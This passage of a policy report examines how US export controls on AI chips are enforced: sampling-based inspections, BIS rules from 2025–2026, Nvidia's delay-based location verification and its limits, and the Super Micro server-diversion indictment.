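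Some customers allegedly copied the label from a server case during the 2024 spot checks, but that wouldn't fool an inspector who had the chip itself. The mail-in plan, however, suits individual cards better than newer hardware such as Nvidia's GB200 racks, which put two GPUs and a central processor on one liquid-cooled board. An inspector would probably have to check these in person.

### What a random sample can catch

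Suppose a buyer has secretly sold 5% of its chips. A chip chosen at random has a 95% chance of still being there, so the chance that 60 randomly chosen chips are all there is 0.95^60, or about 5%. Checking 60 chips therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The formula assumes that the buyer has many more than 60 chips. Beyond that, the total hardly matters, and 60 checks work about as well on 100,000 chips as on 10,000. The share that is missing matters a great deal:

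| Share of chips missing | Chance of finding a gap with 20 checks | With 60 checks | With 300 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 26% |

CNAS applied the same arithmetic to all controlled chips abroad, which it put at about a million in 2023. To have a 90% chance of detecting that 10,000 of them (1%) were missing, BIS would need 229 checks, or about 460 a year if it repeated them every six months. If the stock grew to 10 million, 10,000 chips would be only 0.1% of it, and BIS would need about 5,000 checks a year. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* also proposed 5,000 and argued that the most worrying uses need thousands of chips running for weeks. Such a program could therefore detect supercomputer-scale smuggling but would probably miss someone who diverted 200 chips.

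One research team's best guess in 2023 was that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would be smuggled into China that year. Its median estimate for 2024 was 140,000. If there were four million controlled chips abroad, that would be 3.5% of them, and 85 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Sampling should easily detect smuggling on that scale, but BIS has no list of chips to sample from.

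A gap in the register can result from failed chips as well as smuggling. CNAS estimated that about 5% of heavily used Nvidia A100 chips fail each year. After a year, an honest operator that replaced its failed chips without updating the register would look much like one that had sold 5% of its stock. Operators therefore need to report repairs as well as resales, and an inspector who finds a gap needs to check the repair records before accusing anyone.

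### The foundry rule of January 2025

BIS introduced shared reporting in January 2025, but for an earlier stage of the supply chain. Foundries largely depend on the designer to tell them how powerful the finished product will be. A front company for a Chinese buyer could understate the product's power and have a restricted chip made. It could also order a chip that looked harmless and have another firm package it into something more powerful.

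The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had trouble judging a chip's performance. A contract might forbid the foundry to analyze the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. BIS therefore chose criteria that manufacturers could verify, namely the production process and the number of transistors.

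When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometer or more advanced process, the rule presumes that it is a restricted data-center chip. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or "authorized" under a lighter procedure.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the result has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
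3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Alphabet, and 24 approved packagers. Authorized designers are mostly companies from Taiwan and allied countries that BIS hasn't yet vetted. They must give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry must complete a vetting form. The form's questions include whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether any party seems to be overpaying and whether the stated destination is a freight forwarder. An unresolved "yes" to any question counts as a red flag.

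Every quarter the foundry sends BIS the form, the designer's contact details, and the product names and quantities sold. The first reports, for February to April 2025, were due on May 31. The lighter procedure was temporary. From April 13, 2026, a designer could keep authorized status only if it had applied for full approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying.

BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips, and they serve many designers and packagers. BIS can therefore compare reports from a few large firms that cover many customers. Foundries also gain less by not asking questions, because they have to treat any chip they can't verify as restricted.

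But the rule doesn't extend to servers. Its presumption doesn't apply to items that BIS classifies as computers, and BIS expected the changes to affect mainly foundries that send chips to designers or packagers. The quarterly reports also exclude approved designers, so TSMC can make a million chips for Nvidia without reporting them under this rule, and nobody has to report which integrator buys them.

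Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) that the rule held foundries accountable for verifying that their chips weren't going to restricted entities. That is true of the foundry's own customer, but the foundry doesn't learn about later ones. Extending the method to integrators would also be hard, because an integrator can't verify a distributor's future customers by examining a server, whereas a packager can count a chip's transistors.

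### The Diffusion Rule and the guidance of May 2025

BIS issued a much broader regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, in the same week. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes the rule's central measure as a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips and the computers containing them.

The rule would have required a chip designer or integrator to get a license for each export or show that an exception applied. One exception covered companies both located and headquartered in a group of allied countries. Another covered private companies outside the embargoed countries if they were developing, producing or storing the items. Companies could therefore still have shipped boards to a server factory without a license, but they would often have needed one to ship the finished servers to an operator in Southeast Asia. The rule would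 also have limited how many chips countries such as Malaysia could receive. Operators there could apply for a trusted status, which would have required them to accept security and reporting conditions.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the new administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS planned to rescind it formally and issue a replacement, but Willkie's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) found that the agency had done neither by January 2026.

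BIS published guidance at the same time. It listed more red flags for integrators and other sellers, such as a data center that couldn't confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run the chips. It also warned operators and their suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a customer would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese military-intelligence purposes or for weapons of mass destruction. A designer that sold only to integrators had the same duties as before. The guidance did not create a register or require regular reports.

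Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, thought the Diffusion Rule would have let the government examine the customer as well as the exporter. Without it, she said, the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence", according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*.

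The retreat may also have weakened an older restriction. Reuters reported that Commerce moved on May 31, 2026 to close a potential loophole it had created a year earlier (Freifeld, 2026, *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*). During that year, advanced chips may have been reaching Chinese AI companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia.

### A sale that lawyers called lawful

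Kendler was commenting on a sale that the Wall Street Journal had traced from beginning to end in November 2025. Nvidia sold GB200 chips to Aivres, a server integrator in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold 32 racks, with 72 GPUs each, to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Before the purchase, Aivres had helped Indosat find a customer, the Shanghai startup INF Tech, which would use the 2,304 GPUs remotely.

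Later accounts disagree about where the racks ended up. PC Gamer wrote that the servers were delivered to "Chinese shores", while Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* put them at Indosat's site in Jakarta. The Journal's subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025), places the chips in Indonesia. Zero Hedge's *How China Grabbed Nvidia Racks Through Secret Jakarta Loophole* quotes the Journal's description of the data center, which says it is between a private school and an apartment complex. PC Gamer probably confused access from China with delivery to China.

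Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2023, owned a third of Aivres's parent company. But the restrictions didn't extend to Aivres, an American business, so Nvidia could sell to it. Lawyers told the Journal that the arrangement was legal as long as INF didn't use the chips for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. INF said it did no military research and complied with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers went through the same regulatory process. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluated partners before they received products.

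The companies in this chain seem to have known most of what a custody record would contain. Indosat held the racks, and both Indosat and Aivres knew who the main user would be. A perfect chip register would have shown 2,304 GPUs belonging to Indosat in Jakarta, and a random inspection would have found all of them. If Congress or BIS objected to INF's access, they would need a rule about remote customers, and the seller or operator would have to report who those customers were.

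### The H200 rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a requirement of that kind in its next chip rule, which covered sales to China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licenses for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips. BIS would now judge applications case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions.

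The exporter, which could be the designer or an integrator, has to report the chip's specifications and how many units have gone to American customers. It must also show that the exports won't delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. For each product, the total processing performance sent to China and Macau can't exceed half the total shipped for use in the United States.

The rule requires an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States to test the chips on US soil before export and confirm that they match the specifications in the application. The laboratory can't have a financial stake in any party to the sale. It can test a representative sample from each shipment instead of every chip. The tests cover processing performance, memory and connections, so they can't show where a chip goes afterward. The laboratory could easily record every serial number at this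 point, but the rule doesn't require it to.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse direct shipments from Taiwan to China. Chips made in Asia therefore have to pass through the United States first, which gives BIS an exporter within its jurisdiction.

The exporter makes the certification, but much of the information behind it comes from the Chinese buyer, which has to describe how it will screen users and protect the hardware. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users that are located in China or seven other places, or that have parent companies there. The exporter also has to verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the buyer won't pass trained models to undisclosed users without permission.

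These conditions cover all three custody questions at least at the time of the application, but after delivery the operator is again the only company that can observe who uses the chips. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications, but the rule sets no schedule for outside inspections. *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, called the policy unenforceable. The criticism seems fair about remote users, because BIS would largely be checking a Chinese company's account of its own customers.

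The rule wouldn't have affected the Indosat sale. The racks went to Indonesia, and their chips are too powerful to qualify.

### A duty to report and a reward for reporting

Members of Congress wanted exporters to go on reporting after a sale. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its best-known provision would require chips to have a way of verifying their location, but the bill also contains a reporting duty. Anyone with a license or other authorization to export a covered chip or server would have to notify the head of BIS promptly on obtaining "credible information" of any of the following:

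- The product is somewhere other than the declared location.
- An unauthorized user has it.
- Someone has tampered with it or tried to defeat the location check.

The duty would usually fall on the integrator, because the designer's sale to an American integrator isn't an export. The integrator wouldn't have to look for diversions, so the duty alone would preserve, and perhaps strengthen, companies' existing incentive to know as little as possible. The location check is meant to counter this by sending the exporter information that it can't easily ignore. The duty might not cover an exporter that needed no license, depending on how BIS interpreted "other authorization".

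The bill would separately let the Commerce Department verify who owns exported chips and where they are, and keep a record of their locations and current users. This would create a legal basis for something close to the 2023 register. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the London research institute BISI, reports that the bill advanced to a full House vote in March 2026.

Employees sometimes know what company records don't show. A warehouse worker may see someone replacing the labels on server boxes, and a salesperson may know that the named end user is fictitious. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed another 2025 bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS pay informants a share of the fines that result from their reports and would protect them from employer retaliation.

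The idea is plausible, since an anonymous tip started the Singapore investigation without any such reward. But an informant gets paid only if somebody pays a fine. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) says that the smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to civil or criminal penalties. A shell company with no assets can't fund a reward either. The program would probably work best against large integrators and distributors, which have employees who might talk and money to pay fines.

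### Cost, confidentiality and enforcement

The government's costs look small. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a full register and inspection program would cost $10 million to $12 million a year, about 5% of BIS's budget. Most of this would pay for 33 employees, three in a central office and one at each of 30 offices abroad. At 500 inspections a year, each would cost about $22,000, more than half of the $40,000 CNAS assumed for a chip. At 5,000 a year, the cost per inspection would fall to about $2,400. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing inspection capacity might cost less than $1 million. These figures leave out most of what companies would spend on keeping their register entries current.

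Operators might object to taking working chips out of service. CNAS replied that data centers already replace failed chips 10 to 100 times as often as they would have to provide one for inspection under the program. It also suggested that BIS keep 100 spare chips to lend to owners during inspections. That reply works well for cards, but less so if removing one GPU means shutting down a board with several processors.

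Confidentiality is a more serious problem for integrators. A list of who holds which chips is also a customer list. An integrator wouldn't want rivals to see it, and might not want Nvidia to see it either, particularly if Nvidia plans to sell more complete systems. Integrators could avoid showing the list to other companies by reporting to BIS, as the foundries do, and the entries needn't include what a customer runs on the chips. But a government list of every large AI cluster would attract spies, and foreign operators might dislike reporting to the US government even if the list stayed secret.

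Some designers may need a commercial reason to cooperate. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes lighter export rules for chips with security features that allow better oversight. A designer that built in such features could sell to more countries with less paperwork. But BIS would be relaxing its controls because of features that nobody had yet tested against determined smugglers.

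Enforcement is the hardest part. A register would start with a large gap, because companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips before anyone proposed one, and Shavit doubted that governments could locate them all. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market, but a smuggler could split up an order to qualify. Independent auditors would face the same tricks as company inspectors, and BISI warns that smugglers can pass an audit by displaying replica servers that don't work.

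BIS can't force a foreign company to mail in a chip. It can cut the company off from future purchases, but that threat, like the sellers' contract terms, does little to deter a one-time buyer. CNAS therefore also proposed checks closer to the time of sale. For large orders, sellers would visit the final user's premises before or after shipment, and the contract would forbid resale without a BIS license. Governments in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore could run their own end-user checks, with training from BIS. In 2021 BIS made only about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide across all the products it controls, and about 90% took place after shipment.

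## December 2025: software that reports where a chip is

Registers and inspections depend on buyers, owners and operators giving a true account of a chip. If the chip is running and online, its designer can instead check it directly. Nvidia's recent data-center GPUs leave the factory with a cryptographic identity. Nvidia can use it to recognize a GPU wherever it is running, however many companies have owned it, without the integrator's build record or the distributor's customer list.

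This kind of check shows where the hardware is, which is one of the three custody questions. It shows who holds the chip only if the holder registers under its real name, and it can't show who uses the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) treats location, user and use as separate problems and proposes different methods for each.

### Timing a signed reply

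Satellite positioning is poorly suited to data centers. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the signals are easy to fake and don't get through the walls, so owners would have to install antennas. Brass and Aarne proposed using network delay instead in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in April 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US research group. The method needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location.

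1. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret device key and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature. A valid one shows that the reply is fresh and came from that chip, or at least from someone who has its key.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, and converts it into a maximum distance.

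The conversion relies on the fact that signals have a top speed:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back. In optical fiber, the signal covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. A chip 2,600 km away can't reply in under 26 milliseconds, because the signal has to cover 5,200 km. Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer than the limit.

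Radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chip 2,600 km away could in principle answer in just over 17 milliseconds. An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, acknowledges that an owner with specialized links could make a chip appear closer than it is, but says this would be expensive and likely to show up in other checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many landmarks near high-risk countries and keeping a register of where each chip should be.

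An owner without special links can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply shows very little because, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* points out, added delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be. Repeated slow replies don't prove that the chip has moved, but whoever runs the checks has to treat them as a reason to investigate.

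A reading from one landmark places the chip within a circle, and readings from several landmarks narrow the area to where their circles overlap. Under the design note's proposal, the landmarks would also time signals among themselves to learn how delay relates to distance on the local network. Each landmark would then test the chip around 20 times and keep the fastest result. The distance limit would cover about 95% of the calibration readings, so roughly one legitimate reading in twenty could exceed it. The system would therefore flag a chip only after a consistent pattern of such readings over hours or days.

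Most GPUs can't run the network exchange themselves, so the server's main processor does it. That processor must be able to pass on the GPU's signed messages but not produce them. Otherwise, someone could move the GPU elsewhere and leave the processor in place to send replies on its behalf. Newer designs put the GPU and main processor on one board, which makes them harder to separate.

The method is cheap compared with the hardware it checks. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. That yearly cost is about what CNAS estimated for a register with inspections. An early demonstration simply used Google's cloud servers, according to Transformer.

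### What Nvidia released

Nvidia confirmed on December 10, 2025 that it had built location software, which it had been demonstrating privately. According to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters report in The Star, the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the estimates would be about as good as those from other internet services. The feature would come first to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

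In its own announcement, Nvidia presented the software as an optional tool for data-center operators who want to keep their GPUs healthy and busy, and did not mention smuggling or the delay measurement. Around the same time, Nvidia was inviting customers to try a service called GPU Health, probably the same product under an earlier name. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, free of charge, as Fleet Intelligence.

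The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent collects data such as power use, temperature, workload, errors and software versions from the GPUs, the main processors and the connections between them. It sends the readings to a service that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can view its machines worldwide or site by site. The agent can't change any settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that outsiders can check this.

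A separate integrity check, run daily or on demand, uses the signed identity. Another Nvidia service checks the GPU's signed measurements of its firmware and configuration and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the GPU is genuine and unaltered, but not that the agent's other readings are true, because the operator controls the machine the agent runs on.

Accounts differ on how much the signature covers. Nvidia's launch post describes signatures only on the GPU's measurements. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report based on The Register, says that the chip's certificate also signs the operating data and the network delay. It also matters for custody whether the landmark or the agent measures that delay, because the agent's measurement is only as reliable as the agent, while a landmark with its own clock doesn't depend on the operator's software.

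At launch, the integrity check worked only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. Operators could enroll H100s without it, and NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that a later version added the A100. The chips the first export controls targeted can therefore appear on the dashboard without signed proof of identity.

The site names on the dashboard are weaker evidence of a chip's location than they seem. In an early version, new machines appeared as "Unassigned" until the customer put them into groups, according to NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, so a customer could have described a site however it liked. The agent now assigns machines to sites automatically, but the operator still installs the agent.

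Some of the later changes are useful for audits. Operators can request an inventory report that Nvidia signs digitally, which an integrator or inspector could ask to see. The signature shows that nobody has edited the report since Nvidia's service produced it. Each machine also has a "last seen" time, so an auditor can tell when it stopped checking in. The release notes include a fix for duplicate serial numbers on GB200 GPUs, a bug that matters much more for counting chips than for maintenance.

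In the invented order of 128 chips, if the data-center operator enrolls its ten servers, the designer's service lists 80 GPUs and the server each one is in. If a technician swaps a failed board, the new GPU appears once the agent reports it, so the list stays more current than the integrator's build record. The service doesn't list the other 48 chips, which might be in boxes at the smaller reseller, in a data center whose operator chose not to enroll, or in China.

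The designer may not be free to look up even the 80. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, had inferred that Nvidia could see chips in forbidden regions from the fact that the data is on Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's launch post describes what customers can see but doesn't explain when its own staff may look up a customer's sites.

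### How accurate the tests were

Nvidia's launch material gives no accuracy figure. Researchers have prototyped the delay method on H100s, though Avellar and Grunewald call that version rudimentary. Most of the accuracy figures in the design note come from general research on locating computers over the internet. One study in Europe had a median error below 100 km using 80 landmarks, and another reached similar precision in the United States with 450. Median error reveals little about the worst errors, which could lead to false accusations.

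*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports tests on rented AI hardware. The paper uses RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, to time connections to two of the machines, a V100 and a B200. From those times it calculates where each machine could be and checks whether the result rules out a set of false locations.

| Machine | Measuring points | Tightest distance limit | Result |
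|---|---|---|---|
| Server in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | 3,168 km | Accepted Sofia, but also Reykjavik |
| V100 server | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site; rejected all 11 false sites |
| B200 server | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the declared site; rejected all 11 false sites |

The B200 did best because one measuring device was close enough to get an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which the formula converts to 79 km. Measuring devices can also be somewhere other than their registered position. A 169th device had to be discarded because its reading was physically impossible for the position registered.

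Three machines are too few to estimate an error rate, and nobody was trying to defeat the test. Apart from Reykjavik, the false sites listed for the Sofia server were all on other continents, while a smuggled chip may only have crossed into the next country. An error of 270 km could place a chip in Taiwan on the Chinese mainland. The timed connections also didn't carry a signed reply from the GPU, so the tests covered the method's distance measurement but not its use of the device key.

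Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access and laboratory tools might extract the key. A decoy in a permitted country could then respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else. They propose identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which affect the order in which its parts update a shared counter when they compete to do so.

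The researchers tested the method on 24 rented H200s, with ten runs per chip for each of two challenges. They used eight of the ten runs as the reference and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. Nobody knows yet how well the method works with a million chips, or after years of heavy use. The designer would also have to record the reference runs before sale, so it comes too late for chips already abroad.

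The fingerprint is hard to combine with a distance check because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. An adversary who found a way to run it 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel recognize the problem and say the function needs further work and repeated attempts to break it.

### Chips that don't answer

Delay measurements work only on chips that are powered on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald note that the measurements can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, which is when smuggling typically happens, according to the investigations Transformer cites. A smuggled chip has to be switched on eventually, but its new owner can keep it offline or choose not to install the agent.

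A missing reply would be more informative if every owner had to check in. While enrollment in Fleet Intelligence was voluntary, a chip's absence was no reason for suspicion, and an honest operator was more likely to enroll than a smuggler. In late 2026, The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make the tool mandatory at some AI data centers outside the United States.

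Some operators have good reasons to stay offline, such as handling secret data. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says these sites could have periodic in-person audits instead. That brings back the problems of physical inspection, but for fewer sites.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Before Washington moved to restrict remote access, a GPU could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as an investor put it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. The Korea Times cites an S&P Global estimate that Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-center capacity. Perfect location software would show all of that hardware in Malaysia, just as it would have shown Indosat's racks in Jakarta.

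### Backdoors, kill switches and privacy

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip on July 31, 2025, months before the company announced any location software. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator referred to US lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Fortune (2025).

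The following week Nvidia set out its case in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's security, and a kill switch lets somebody disable the hardware remotely. Nvidia argued that attackers would eventually find and exploit either one. It added that its GPUs run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as data centers. It cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found basic flaws.

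In its post, Nvidia argues against hidden access and remote shutdown but accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. Nvidia's own software, which came four months later, fits that description because customers install it themselves and can read its code. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) presented the post as an appeal against location checks.

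Reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip require different mechanisms. To report its location, a chip only has to sign a message, and someone has to time it. To disable the chip, a designer would need to build in a way to stop it from working, on command or when it lacks permission. Transformer points out that neither the delay method nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch. Nvidia said that its servers couldn't send instructions back to the chips and that "there is no kill switch."

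Chinese officials and other foreign buyers still have some reason to worry that software for reporting a chip's location could lead to controls that disable it. The design note suggests that chips could slow down or stop after failing location checks, once the checks had proved accurate and secure. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the House version of the bill, has advocated licenses that owners would have to renew periodically to keep their chips running. In a talk titled *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, he described legislation that would require proof of location but only a study of such licenses. By November 2026 he was planning a separate bill to make an active license compulsory, according to *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* on the Israeli news site ynet.

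ynet cites a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that found delay checks the most efficient and economical option. But according to the study, they reveal smuggling only afterward and can't switch off a chip, which is the case for going further. An expiring license would make smuggled hardware useless, but it would also give its issuer the power over customers that Nvidia warned about in its post.

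US trade groups objected to the burden as well. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and others asked Congress for a full feasibility review before any mandate. Opponents also feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Nvidia's software has largely resolved the objection about burden, at least for newer chips. The fear about lost customers is harder to test, because buyers with few alternatives may have put up with tracking they disliked.

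Cost is a weaker objection to location tracking in AI chips than in cheap ones. An Infineon executive told Semiconductor Engineering that building it in would have turned a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one (*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*). The same $3 would hardly matter on a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

Supporters such as CAIS Action Fund argue that the method adds no new hardware vulnerabilities because it uses identity features the chips already have, which seems right. But an agent on every server is one more program to protect, and Nvidia's release notes already list several security fixes, including one that blocked outside access to the agent in some installations.

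Customers also have commercial secrets to protect. Fleet Intelligence's readings show how many GPUs a cloud company has and how busy they are, though Nvidia says the tool doesn't collect the data or AI models on a server. Nvidia runs its own cloud service, DGX Cloud, so some customers would be sending these readings to a competitor. A location check needs only a chip's identity and a few response times, and an independent company could run the landmarks. Nvidia put location into a tool that collects much more, probably because operators had their own reason to install it.

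## March 2026: the Super Micro indictment

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges accusing three people associated with Super Micro of conspiring to divert the company's AI servers to China. It is the largest US prosecution over AI chips so far by dollar value. The case involves nearly every check that existed before location software, including the buyer's paperwork, the integrator's compliance reviews, site audits and a government inspection.

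### The charges and where they stand

The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro who was a senior vice president and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor who worked as a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were supposedly for its own use. That company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer in Southeast Asia. The buyer then allegedly sent them to China.

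The indictment calls the buyer "Company-1". A May 2026 Bloomberg report by Hawkins and Lindberg, *US said to suspect Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*, identified it as OBON Corp. of Bangkok, citing anonymous sources. OBON's import records match the dates in the indictment, with its imports of AI servers falling steeply when Super Micro paused shipments to Company-1 in October 2024 and picking up again in 2025. Bloomberg's sources also said that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denied any involvement. Neither OBON nor Alibaba is a defendant.

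The $2.5 billion is what OBON bought. The Justice Department doesn't give a total for how much of that reached China, only a figure for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers allegedly went there. OBON's imports climbed steeply that spring, shortly before the Diffusion Rule would have required licenses for chip sales to Thailand. Until then, Super Micro could generally ship to a Thai company without a license. Sending the servers on to China required a license, which prosecutors say nobody had.

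Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* gives his sentencing date as September 8, 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, and his trial is due to begin in March 2027. The judge postponed it from November 2026 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. The lawyer said the company's response could produce documents useful to the defense, according to Rubenfeld's *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (2026).

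### Four kinds of check

OBON's paperwork named the company as the end user. The defendants and OBON's executives allegedly wrote false documents to support that claim, but there were signs that OBON might be a reseller. Thairath Online found that the company had registered in 2018 with capital of 100 million baht, roughly $3 million, and that its stated business was trading, importing and exporting computers. In December 2024 BIS had made uncertainty about the end user a red flag. But OBON had announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in a small Bangkok data center, so it could plausibly have been buying some of the servers for itself.

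Super Micro's compliance team looked at the pattern of orders and at whether OBON had room for the machines. OBON brought in nearly $100 million of revenue in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and the rapid growth led the team to pause shipments that October and begin an audit. The team paused them again in April 2025, but the company quickly lifted that hold. The reviews allegedly failed to stop the sales because Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds removed and Chang helped produce false leases showing that OBON had enough data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a detailed account of the indictment.

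In August 2025 the integrator sent auditors to check whether the servers were still at the buyer's storage sites. Prosecutors say the defendants had replaced the real machines with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels, and that Chang had arranged for a "friendly" auditor. According to KION, one auditor was away from the site being entertained at the buyer's expense while Sun supplied photos and videos of the servers.

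An honest auditor in the warehouse might have been fooled too, because nobody expected machines in storage to be running. A better audit would have powered up a few at random and checked their GPUs' signed identities. The auditor could also have asked why a young cloud business was leaving thousands of expensive servers switched off while newer chips reduced their value.

Within days of the August audit, BIS asked Super Micro to stop all shipments to OBON, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors filed the indictment. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer inspected a warehouse, again to check whether the purchased servers were there. The defendants allegedly used some of the same replicas, and Sun allegedly made false statements to the officer.

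This inspection may not have fooled the government. The Justice Department describes the preparations only as an attempt to pass it, and surveillance cameras recorded them. BIS had already stopped the shipments, and charges followed three months later. But the inspection came about seven months after the $510 million in servers had allegedly left for China, too late to prevent those shipments, though it could help build a criminal case.

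After the indictment, senators asked the Commerce Department for stronger checks of this kind. In a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, they requested independent, in-person verification of end users before BIS reauthorized licenses for advanced Nvidia hardware going to China or Southeast Asian intermediaries. They also asked that future license applications include commitments outsiders could audit. Neither measure would have affected most of OBON's purchases, because sales to Thailand generally needed no license.

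### What Super Micro and Nvidia could see

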